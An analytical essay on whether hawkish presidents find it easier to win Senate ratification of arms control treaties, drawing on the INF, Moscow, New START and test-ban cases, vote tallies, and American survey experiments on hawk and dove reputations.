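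In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze movement campaigned for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Bush boasted in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects the boast and credits popular protest. Some of the administration's own papers support him. In October 1981 Weinberger recommended a bold plan "to capture world opinion", and the Pentagon had borrowed the zero option from Europeans. A 1983 Defense Department paper warned that European opponents of the new missiles would lose interest in the talks if Washington abandoned the zero option.

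Protest thus helped bring the proposal for zero missiles into the negotiations and keep it there. But a freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and stopped the US deployments that Moscow later made concessions to remove. The treaty probably needed both the demand for zero and the US missiles in Europe, and Reagan was unusual in wanting both. In *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war* (2024), the columnist and Reagan biographer Max Boot complains that Republicans now remember only the pressure and cite it as a model for dealing with China. He calls this version of events a myth.

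### Whether a Democrat could have sold it

Leffler doubts that a Democrat would have seized the chance Gorbachev offered or could have won the same political support. Reagan's reputation for toughness, he writes, "afforded him flexibility that other U.S. politicians did not have". Goldfien quotes this passage as evidence for the hawk's advantage, so the two scholars' views should count as one informed opinion. Gorbachev agreed with them, writing after Reagan's death in 2004 that Reagan's most important quality had been that he "had the trust of the American people".

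If a Democratic president had submitted the same treaty in 1988, with its inspections and two-for-one exchange of missiles, opponents would have needed Hollings and 33 of the Senate's 46 Republicans to block it. In the actual debate, opponents never won more than 28 votes for any amendment, and most of those senators went on to support the treaty. But the Republicans were considering a treaty from a president of their own party, and even then Dole had withheld his support in December. He would have had no more reason to help a Democratic president than Baker had in 1979.

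A Democratic president would probably also have won ratification of the INF Treaty, but by a smaller margin and with more concessions to its critics. Those critics worried most about Soviet conventional forces, so the obvious concession would have been more money for NATO's armies. This is a guess based on how Carter bargained, but it fits the treaty's terms better than the claim that only Reagan could have succeeded.

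It is harder to say whether Gorbachev would have offered a Democrat the same terms. Yakovlev's memorandum suggests that the strength of the American right helped win the February concession, so a Democrat might have received a less generous proposal and faced a more hostile Senate. But Gorbachev wanted cuts for his own reasons, and Carter, a Democrat, was president when NATO decided to deploy the new missiles.

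### The end of the treaty

In July 2014, the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. The charge was more credible because the administration favored arms control. In October 2018, Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, and he did not ask the Senate for a vote. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

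## The Moscow Treaty, the test ban and New START: Republican and Democratic presidents compared

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Barack Obama, a Democrat, had signed it in April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, after he had promised billions of dollars for the nuclear arsenal. Seven years earlier, under his Republican predecessor, George W. Bush, the Senate had approved the Moscow Treaty without a vote against. That treaty made similar cuts but had almost no provisions for verifying them. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz compare the two treaties as a second test of the ratification premium. In one respect they are a better match than the two SALT agreements, because both needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

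### Bush's thin treaty

Bush and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002 after five months of talks. Each country was to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* puts the starting figure at about 6,000 each. Woolf (2003) told Congress in *Nuclear Arms Control* that the Russians had wanted counting and elimination rules like those in START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty. The final treaty required neither the destruction of weapons nor special monitoring, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*.

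John Kerry, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The administration replied that no strategic treaty had ever required the permanent destruction of weapons, and that inspections under START I would be enough. But START I would expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Kerry proposed stronger verification and lost by 50 votes to 45, with Joseph Biden, a leading Democrat on foreign affairs, joining the Republican Richard Lugar against any amendments. The Foreign Relations Committee attached mild conditions. In one, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, it asked the president for an annual report on the progress of the cuts.

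The Senate consented to the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*, 2003). Bush thanked Lugar and Biden for the unanimous result (The White House, *President Bush Commends Senate for Action on Moscow Treaty*, 2003).

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz attribute the Moscow Treaty's easy passage to Bush's standing as a hawk and to good relations with Moscow. But the terms also suited hawks, since the United States could store the warheads it removed and put them back later, and doves preferred a modest treaty to none. The vote therefore shows that a hawk could get a treaty with weak verification past the Senate, but it does not show whether he could have sold cuts that hawks disliked.

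### What Obama paid

According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, the treaty looked like a "no brainer", with support from military leaders and virtually every former Republican secretary of state and defence.

| | Moscow Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployed long-range warheads | 1,700–2,200 | 1,550 |
| Limit on deployed missiles and bombers | None | 700 |
| Verification | START I inspections, due to lapse in 2009 | A new inspection system |
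| Senate vote | 95–0 | 71–26 |
| Republicans voting in favour | 100% | 33% |

New START's lower warhead ceiling makes it look more ambitious than it was. Its rules counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty cut deeper. Hawks had new reasons for caution in 2010. Russia had invaded Georgia two years before, the inspection system was new, and a line in the treaty's preamble linked offensive weapons to missile defence. But anyone worried about cheating should still have preferred New START, because it provided for inspections and the Moscow Treaty did not.

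Many Republicans worried about Obama as a negotiator. Jeff Sessions, a senator from Alabama, argued that people with a "fundamental philosophy that we should go to zero nuclear weapons in the world" would not bargain effectively. His concern was that a president who wants an agreement too much will concede too much to get it, which differs a little from the fear that a dove will sign an unsafe deal. Reagan had also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, yet only five senators opposed his INF Treaty, so the belief seems to have counted against Obama because he lacked Reagan's record of toughness. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps, Saunders and Schultz that Bush could have said "trust us", whereas senators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". McFaul was not a neutral witness, but his account matches the concern Sessions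 raised from the other side.

When Obama sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the laboratories and factories that maintain America's warheads. In November he raised the figure to more than $85 billion. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) described the change as $4.1 billion more over five years. The arms control analyst Kingston Reif explains that the new plan added about $5 billion over the decade, $4.1 billion of it in the financial years 2012 to 2016.

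The two promised increases accounted for only roughly $15 billion of the $85 billion. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* puts the increase Obama pledged in May at $10 billion over ten years. Obama accepted that the weapons complex needed investment, but said the plan went beyond what he would have chosen. On 18 December he wrote to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, that the treaty would not limit missile defence and that the planned system in Europe was going ahead.

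### Kyl's withdrawal and Corker's endorsement

Obama aimed these offers at Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Kyl had made clear that his position would depend on the weapons budget, and his colleagues more or less let him negotiate for them. "When he talks, we listen", said Lamar Alexander of Tennessee. Officials had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010.

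On 2 November the Republicans gained six Senate seats and won the House. Two weeks later Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish work on the treaty before the new members arrived. A Senate aide told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up". Obama needed at least nine Republican votes and would need more after the new year, so he decided to seek them without Kyl. On 18 November he appeared with Henry Kissinger, James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, who had all been senior officials under Republican presidents.

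Obama left the money for nuclear modernisation in place. Republicans offered amendments to New START on missile defence, verification and short-range weapons, and the Senate rejected them all, since any change to the treaty's text would have required Russia's agreement. It accepted two amendments by Kyl on modernisation, which changed only the Senate's own resolution. Kyl still said on 19 December that he would vote no.

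Two days later Alexander announced his support. Bob Corker, Tennessee's other Republican senator, quickly followed, as did four more. Corker said that ratification and "all the things we have done" because of the treaty were in the national interest, which suggests that the spending mattered to him. He told the *New York Times* that the vote was "not even a close call".

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz treat Corker as the endorser who replaced Kyl. He fits that role better than Nunn did in 1979, because his voting record was to the right of the pivotal senator's. But Alexander spoke first, and nine Republicans had already voted to open the debate. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had also urged approval. Corker seems to have been one of several people who reassured wavering Republicans, and it is hard to say how much his endorsement added.

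Kyl's conduct fits the model less well. He obtained much of what he had asked for and opposed the treaty anyway. The *National Review* told its readers that he had at least won more money for modernisation and the letter on missile defence. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz allow that an endorser may raise his demands after the signing. But, as with SALT II, the treaty and the side payment did not go through together. Carter had given hawks their defence increase but never got his treaty ratified. New START was binding as soon as both countries had ratified it, while the money depended on ten years of budgets. Three years later, spending had fallen short of what Obama had promised, as Reif reported, and Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee tried to block funds for carrying out New START.

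### Clinton's test ban

Kyl had already defeated one Democratic president in 1999, when he led the campaign against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Bill Clinton had signed the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on it for two years. Then Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, who also opposed the treaty, suddenly scheduled a vote for 12 October. AIP (1999), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, remarked that the majority party can call a vote when it expects to win.

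Clinton campaigned hard in the week he had left. Present and past chairmen of the Joint Chiefs attended a White House rally, according to the Arms Control Association. Senators from both parties tried to arrange a postponement, probably until 2001, but failed on the day of the vote, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). On 13 October the treaty lost by 48 votes to 51 (Voteview, *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*), 19 short of the two thirds it needed. Only four Republicans supported it. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, called it the first arms control agreement the Senate had turned down in the nuclear age.

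Many of the Republicans who voted no wanted the United States to keep refraining from tests, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). They accepted the policy but would not make it binding on Clinton's terms. This is consistent with the credibility gap, but also with a party using its majority to embarrass a president. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz list the vote without studying it as a case, so they do not settle whether Clinton could have won 19 more votes by offering more.

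### Counting the treaties

*The Ratification Premium* has a table of the major arms control treaties since 1945 to which Washington and Moscow were both parties. The version here corrects several entries.

| Treaty | Signed | President | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 (1963) | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space | 1967 | Johnson (D) | 88–0 (1967) | 100% | 100% |
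| Non-Proliferation | 1968 | Johnson (D) | 83–15 (1969) | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 (1972) | 98% | 98% |
| Interim Agreement | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 (1972) | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban | 1974 | Nixon (R) | 98–0 (1990) | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions | 1976 | Ford (R) | 98–0 (1990) | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II | 1979 | Carter (D) | No vote | – | – |
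| INF | 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | 1990 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4 (1991) | 100% | 90% |
| START I | 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% |
| START II | 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 (1996) | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 (2003) | 100% | 100% |
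| New START | 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% |

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz give the Moscow Treaty vote as 94–0 in 2002, which the Senate's roll call contradicts. They date the signing of New START to 2009, but the Congressional Record (2010) gives 8 April 2010. They also report that 90% of Democrats supported it, although ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that none voted against it. For the Non-Proliferation, Conventional Forces and START I treaties, they appear to give the year the treaty took effect instead of the year of the vote, so they mark START I as approved under a Democrat, although the elder Bush was still president when the Senate voted. These discrepancies do not change the tally.

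The Senate approved all nine agreements signed by Republicans and four of the six signed by Democrats. Two failures among fifteen agreements can fall in 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 possible pairs, and 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 of those pairs consist of two Democratic treaties. If the failures had fallen at random, an exact test puts the probability that both would be Democratic at 15/105, or 0.14, about one in seven. With only two failures, no result could look worse for Democrats, so this comparison could not have reached the one-in-twenty threshold that researchers usually apply.

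The figure also depends on what counts as a treaty and as a failure. The Senate never voted on SALT II. Without it, there is one failure among fourteen treaties, and the chance that it falls on a Democrat is 5/14, or 0.36. Five of the original fifteen treaties were open to many countries or to whole alliances. Of the ten between only Washington and Moscow, the Senate approved all eight Republican treaties and one of the two Democratic ones. That one was New START, which The Washington Times (2010) called the first arms deal with Russia negotiated by a Democratic administration to pass the Senate.

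The Senate did not approve two of the Republican treaties until 1990: the Threshold Test Ban, which Nixon signed in 1974, and the treaty on peaceful explosions, which Ford signed in 1976. A count made in 1989 would have listed both as unapproved, along with SALT II. If only treaties approved while the signing president was still in office are counted, Republicans succeeded with six out of nine and Democrats with three out of six.

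The fifteen are also not a fair sample. Presidents avoid signing agreements they expect to be defeated, so the table leaves out every agreement that a dove abandoned or a hawk never wanted. Republicans held the White House in 1972, when relations with Moscow were warming, and from 1987 to 1992, when Soviet and then Russian leaders were willing to make large concessions. Some entries are hardly separate events, since Nixon signed both halves of SALT I on the same day. Above all, four of these treaties already disprove the claim that only a hawkish administration could sell arms limits, and even if all six had failed, that would not prove a seventh was impossible.

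### Party or reputation

The tally sorts presidents by party, whereas the saying is about toughness. John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on catching up with Soviet missiles, and Lyndon Johnson signed his two treaties while fighting in Vietnam. Few voters would have called either man a dove. Counting their three treaties as hawks' treaties gives hawks twelve approvals out of twelve and leaves Carter, Clinton and Obama with one out of three. The probability that both failures would fall among those last three treaties by chance is 3/105, or 0.03. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so the low probability mostly shows how much the calculation depends on how presidents are classified.

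Democratic support for agreements signed by Republicans never fell below 96%, while Republican support for treaties signed by Democrats was 76% in 1963, 7% in 1999 and 33% in 2010. Most Democratic senators probably want arms limits whoever signs them, since simple partisanship would have given them as much reason to deny Nixon or Reagan a triumph. If so, a Republican president starts with nearly all the opposition's votes and needs only some of his own party's, while a Democrat needs votes from Republicans who dislike arms limits. Republicans would have this advantage even if nobody judged a deal by the president's reputation.

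A few episodes help to separate party from reputation. Jackson, a Democrat, accepted Nixon's promises over SALT I but fought Carter over SALT II. Party loyalty cannot explain this. The elder Bush signed START II seventeen days before he left office, and the Senate voted on it in January 1996, when Clinton was preparing to run for re-election. Republican senators could easily have voted against it to deny Clinton a success, but 91% of them voted for it. The terms probably helped, because START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which were Russia's main strength.

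New START is evidence for the opposite view. The treaty's text did not change between May and November 2010, but Kyl became harder to satisfy after his party won an election. McConnell complained about "some politician's desire to declare a political victory". Most of the former Republican secretaries of state, who knew the subject and did not have to face primary voters, endorsed the treaty. They may also have been more moderate than the senators of 2010, which could explain some of their support.

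By 2010 the Senate had no hawkish Democrats like Henry Jackson, and all 56 Democrats present voted for New START. Because nearly every hawk was a Republican, the roll call cannot show whether senators voted no because the president was a dove or because he was a Democrat. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's model cannot separate the two motives either.

Polarization strengthens both motives. It moves the pivotal senator further from a Democratic president's views and gives opponents more to gain from his defeat. The model predicts that more Democratic presidents will face the credibility gap, make larger concessions for shallower cuts, and use executive agreements to avoid the Senate. Kerry, who managed New START in the Senate debate, said "70 votes is yesterday's 95." Public opinion gave the treaty little protection. Most Americans favoured it in a Pew survey that month, but 83% had heard little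 or nothing about it.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, during Trump's second term. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, notes that Trump first said this sounded "like a good idea" and later remarked, "if it expires, it expires". He never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on the day the treaty lapsed, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His officials wanted to include Russia's short-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

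In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). By December the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), an editorial critical of Trump. The Senate has approved every arms treaty that a Republican president has signed with Moscow, but it had no such treaty to consider in 2026.

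Democrats may be less dependable than they were for Nixon and Reagan. Early in the year some of them introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor to New START, which suggests they would vote for one. But their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a betrayal of the United States", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He accused the president of bowing to America's adversaries, the kind of charge Republicans used to make against Democrats.

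## What survey experiments show about voters

Counting only the treaties that presidents chose to sign introduces selection bias. A dove who expects voters to punish an overture to a rival will wait until it looks safe, so the historical record will contain mostly doves who succeeded. Goldfien cites a 2024 article by James Kim as evidence that doves may pursue diplomacy when they are far enough ahead in the polls to take the risk.

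Presidents' decisions about when to approach a rival can hide a dove's political handicap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an approach lowers a dove's approval by 20 points and a hawk's by 5, and that neither will try it if approval would fall below 50%. The dove then acts only at 70% or higher, and the hawk at 55% or higher. Every president who tries keeps at least 50% approval, so a historian might conclude that reputation made no difference. The historian would miss the cases where a dove with 60% approval decided against an attempt that a hawk with the same approval would have made.

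Survey experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose what the president in the scenario does and randomly assign respondents to read about a hawk or a dove. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond sampling error must then come from the president's reputation.

### President Richards and the Arctic

The best-known test is Mattes and Weeks's *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In April and May 2017, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional President Richards in 2027 (Mattes and Weeks 2018). They randomly varied whether Richards had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, with the Arctic as a flashpoint. Half the respondents then read that Richards had removed troops from the region and cancelled military exercises there. The other half read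 that he had kept to the existing policy, so the experiment compared conciliation with standing firm and did not test escalation.

In *The Gendered Peace Premium*, Blair and Schwartz (2021) repeated the experiment, closely following this design and describing the leaders in blunt terms. Their hawk believed that peace depended on being "ready for war" and was willing to use force. Their dove preferred "to act peacefully" and would use force only as a last resort. The conciliatory president withdrew a third of the American forces in the Arctic without waiting for China to reciprocate.

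Respondents in the original experiment disliked conciliation from either kind of president. Compared with standing firm, it raised the share who disapproved of how Richards was doing his job by 35 percentage points if he was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk. Mattes and Weeks take the difference as the hawk's advantage:

(dove conciliates − dove stands firm) − (hawk conciliates − hawk stands firm) = 35 − 12 = 23 points

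The 23 points measure how much more conciliation raises disapproval of a dove than of a hawk. The gap in disapproval between a conciliatory dove and a conciliatory hawk may differ, because a dove who stands firm is also acting against type and may gain from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of voters disapproved of a dove who kept the troops in place and 35% disapproved of a hawk who did the same. If conciliation raised those figures to 55% and 47%, the conciliatory hawk would face only 8 points less disapproval than the conciliatory dove. The other 15 points would come from the firm dove's advantage over the firm hawk. If voters instead preferred the firm hawk to the firm dove, the gap between the two conciliatory presidents would be wider than 23 points.

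The reported changes do not show whether a dove could make peace and keep a majority, because that depends on the starting level of disapproval. An increase of 35 points leaves fewer than half disapproving only if fewer than 15% disapproved of the dove who stood firm. A fictional president with no past might start that low, but few real ones do. The question was also about the president's performance, and a voter can think less of a president for making an agreement without wanting the Senate to reject it. The result is good evidence that doves have a handicap, but it gives little indication of whether that handicap would stop them from making peace.

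### Why respondents trusted the hawk more

Mattes and Weeks found support for two explanations of the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, as the economists' models predict. They were also more likely to regard a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which fits Schultz's argument. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign these opinions at random. They asked respondents for their opinions after they had rated the president, and some may have been justifying their ratings.

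The last stage of the experiment also helps separate the two explanations. Respondents learned either that China had responded with friendship or that it had taken advantage of the United States, and then rated Richards again. If a president's hawkishness matters only as evidence that the gesture will work, it should stop mattering once people know the outcome. It still mattered in both cases. After a failure, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove significantly more. After a success, they still penalised the dove but rewarded the hawk, the only time in the experiment that conciliation improved a president's standing. Something besides a forecast of China's behaviour must have affected the ratings, and the obvious candidate is the perception that the hawk is a moderate.

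Blair and Schwartz got a more mixed result. They surveyed 2,141 American adults in two waves, in October 2020 and July 2021, and found that conciliation hurt a dove by 12.8 points more than a hawk, a little over half the original figure. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that chance could move the original estimate by about 11 points either way and theirs by about 8, so the two do not clearly conflict. Once respondents heard that China had withdrawn its forces and agreed to share the Arctic's resources, the dove's extra penalty fell to 3.9 points. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

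In the replication, most of the hawk's advantage disappeared once the uncertainty was gone, as the economists' theory predicts. But few people disapprove of any leader after good news, which limits how large any gap can be. The safest reading of the two experiments is that a hawk's reputation helps most between the announcement and the results. For an arms treaty, that period includes the Senate vote.

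### Whether a party has a reputation too

Respondents read a few plain sentences about Richards's reputation, but voters often know little about a real president's foreign policy views beyond the party label. The experiments give little support to the idea that the label alone would give any Republican something like Nixon's advantage. Neither Mattes and Weeks nor Blair and Schwartz found that respondents punished Democrats significantly more than Republicans for conciliation in general. In the original experiment, though, the penalty for being a dove was larger for a Democrat than for a Republican.

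*Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* (Kertzer, Brooks and Brooks 2021) used two national survey experiments to test whether Americans expect Democrats and Republicans to hold distinct positions on foreign policy. It found that these expectations vary by issue but are generally weaker and less distinct than in domestic politics. Arms control may be an exception. Blair and Schwartz cite the paper as evidence that the public associates Democrats with arms control and Republicans with higher defence spending, the same issues on which presidents have bargained with the Senate.

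The parties may also have become easier to tell apart since 2021. Kertzer and colleagues found that voters' stereotypes matched the real distribution of opinion in each party surprisingly well, so if the parties' supporters move apart, the stereotypes should diverge too. Responsible Statecraft's *Red or Blue?* reports a Chicago Council on Global Affairs finding that the partisan divide over foreign policy has widened for decades and is still growing. In YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026), 44% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats described themselves as hawks.

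That difference partly reflects the word "hawk". YouGov asked half its sample whether the United States should use military force frequently or rarely, without mentioning hawks or doves. On that wording, 22% of Republicans favored frequent use, half the share who chose the hawkish side when the bird names were included. Among Democrats, 5% did. Each figure for Republicans comes from fewer than 150 people, and YouGov ran the survey in early March 2026, about a week after the United States went to war with Iran. Still, many Republicans seem to like being called hawks more than they like using force, which would help a Republican president who wanted to keep a hawkish reputation while negotiating.

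### Women who make peace

Many voters also assume that women are more inclined to peace than men, so a woman who approaches a rival may face the same disadvantage as a dove, whatever her views. Blair and Schwartz tested this in August 2021 with 892 US citizens, using the Arctic scenario without saying whether the president was a hawk or a dove. Conciliation hurt a female president by 11.6 points more than a male one. Respondents thought her strategy less wise and, by a wider margin, her less competent, but they did not see her as more extreme. The penalty was 23.6 points among Republican respondents and 6.2 among everyone else. It almost vanished after respondents learned that the gesture had worked.

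| Experiment | Who paid more for conciliation | Extra disapproval | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattes and Weeks, 2017 | Doves, compared with hawks | 23 points | Dove penalised, hawk rewarded |
| Blair and Schwartz, 2020–21 | Doves, compared with hawks | 12.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Blair and Schwartz, August 2021 | Women, compared with men | 11.6 points | 1.7 points, not significant |

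When the scenario did say whether the president was a hawk or a dove, the overall penalty for women was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that respondents had been inferring the president's views from her sex, and that a woman with a well-known record as a hawk might escape most of the penalty. Some of it remained among respondents from the other party. Democrats punished a conciliatory Republican woman 20 points more than a conciliatory Republican man. Blair and Schwartz did not expect this result and call their analysis of party differences exploratory, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

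The reverse effect appears when leaders act tough. *Why More Female Leaders Won't Lead to More Peace* (Schwartz and Blair 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which respondents punished women about 14 points less than men for making the same military threat. It also quotes Barnett Rubin, an Obama administration adviser on Afghanistan, who said Hillary Clinton was very reluctant to pursue peace with the Taliban. He thought a woman who hoped to be the first female president had to leave no doubt that she was the toughest person on national security. This is one official's interpretation, but if he was right, Clinton's caution is an example of selection bias, since the record doesn't include peace initiatives that leaders avoid. *The Gendered Peace Premium* (Blair and Schwartz 2023), the published version of their study, concludes that women can still make peace but that doing so hurts them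 more politically.

Researchers have tested these effects almost entirely on Americans. Two earlier experiments in Israel, which Blair and Schwartz review, found that students preferred peace proposals from men to those from women. One had only 80 participants, and neither gave the negotiators' party, so students may have assumed that the women came from the more dovish Labor party. Goldfien's 2025 review applies the hawk's advantage to Israel using the history of Begin's negotiations with Sadat, not a survey. It also cites research suggesting that foreign publics may respond better to doves.

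### Nearly everyone likes arms control talks

Conciliation was unpopular in the Arctic experiment, which at first seems inconsistent with what Americans say about arms control. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, report a survey of 1,000 US adults that the polling company Ipsos carried out in September and October 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Between 84% and 88% of Democrats, Republicans and independents favoured negotiating a replacement for New START with Russia. Negotiating an arms control treaty with China had the support of 93% of Democrats and 84–85% of the other two groups.

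The most likely explanation for the contrast is that the two studies asked about different policies. President Richards gave up a military position and hoped that China would respond, whereas a treaty binds both countries and usually lets each check on the other. The 12-point rise in disapproval for a hawk and the 35-point rise for a dove may therefore overstate the disapproval either would face for signing a treaty with inspections. The hawk's advantage may also shrink, because inspections give voters a reason for confidence whoever is president.

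Support for talks is also shallower than it appears from the percentages. Only 15% of respondents could say with confidence what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After reading a description of the treaty, 94% called it important to American security. Respondents who first learned of the treaty from the survey had not weighed it against anything before endorsing it. The questions also did not specify a president, terms or any drawbacks.

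Asked for the most compelling reason against talks with China, 39% of respondents chose the danger that China would cheat. Relatively few chose the reason closest to the credibility gap, that the current administration could not negotiate good terms (13% for China and 19% for Russia). But respondents could choose only one reason, and the fear of cheating is the one a trusted hawk is supposed to relieve. People worried about Chinese cheating might worry more if a dove had negotiated the treaty, and their answers would not show this.

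Views outside the United States look similar. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) found that almost 90% of respondents across five countries approved of an arms control deal with China. In each country, more than a third named cheating as the best objection. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf followed this with *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), which included an experiment on how messages from experts and politicians affect opinion in the United States and Britain. According to the center, they argue that because the public knows so little about arms control, it judges each treaty by simple rules of thumb, and that such messages easily change its opinions.

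SALT II fits the argument made by Smetana and colleagues, since support for the treaty fell sharply in 1979 while most Americans still favoured limiting nuclear weapons. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which became a partisan dispute, as a more recent warning. Hawkish and dovish presidents alike can count on public approval for opening talks. A reputation for toughness is more likely to matter later, when opponents have the text of an agreement to attack.

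### What a one-paragraph scenario leaves out

The respondents read about the fictional President Richards's decision and rated him within minutes, without hearing from the opposition, his own party or the generals. A real president would have to defend a treaty for months, and the opposition's attacks would probably widen a dove's disadvantage.

A long debate gives voters more to judge by than the president's character. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated several well-known survey experiments with different amounts of background. Adding detail weakened the effects, but whether the situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference. Jost and Kertzer (2024) found that when cabinet advisers disagree, Americans defer heavily to those with military experience, even on non-military questions. A dove with the generals' support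 might therefore partly overcome the disadvantage of a dovish reputation, though such support was not enough for Carter.

Every respondent also learns the president's reputation from the scenario, whereas many people outside an experiment have no clear idea of it. Blair and Schwartz cite a 2014 poll on Hillary Clinton, who had by then served as a senator and secretary of state. About a third of Americans considered her a hawk, a third a dove, and a third weren't sure. Scholars can also disagree about a president's standing. When Trump agreed to meet Kim Jong Un of North Korea in 2018, Mattes and Weeks expected his hawkish reputation to help him at home, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical that he had a hawk's advantage.

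A single scenario is weak evidence about arms limits in general. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, argue that most survey experiments on foreign policy cover only one issue and so miss how much leaders' influence varies between issues. The Arctic experiment concerns troops, which people can easily picture. Limits on warheads or software are harder to picture and check, so voters might rely more on their opinion of the president or pay no attention at all.

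If voters pay little attention, what matters most is the opinion senators expect them to have. Kertzer and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A senator with the same mistaken view could overestimate the danger of voting for a dove's treaty. Senators may also react to a president's reputation much as voters do. Kertzer (2022) reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. This is some reason to think the hawk's advantage extends to the Senate, although senators, unlike the respondents to these surveys, can examine the evidence themselves.

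## What the rival wants, and who makes the first move

In the Arctic experiments, Americans judged a US president. But a conciliatory president also needs the rival to respond favourably, and a long hawkish record that reassures Americans may alarm foreign officials and make them suspect that a peace proposal is a trick.

In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Schultz asked who makes the first move. His article is the source of the argument that a hawk who turns to diplomacy gains votes by moving towards the centre. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, list it among several articles that also consider which leaders make cooperation last, and in which moderate hawks have the best chance of doing so. An extreme hawk, like the most hawkish president in *The Ratification Premium*, could sell an agreement but doesn't want one.

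### How Americans answer a foreign hawk

In *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, Mattes and Weeks (2022) reversed their Arctic scenario, so that Russia made the gesture and Americans had to respond. They ran two experiments, with 2,389 US adults in April 2021 and 2,186 in May. Respondents read about a fictional Russian president in 2027 who had a reputation for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions. He announced that he hoped to find common ground and was closing some of Russia's Arctic bases. Respondents then chose whether the United States should close some of its own bases, keep them all or build more.

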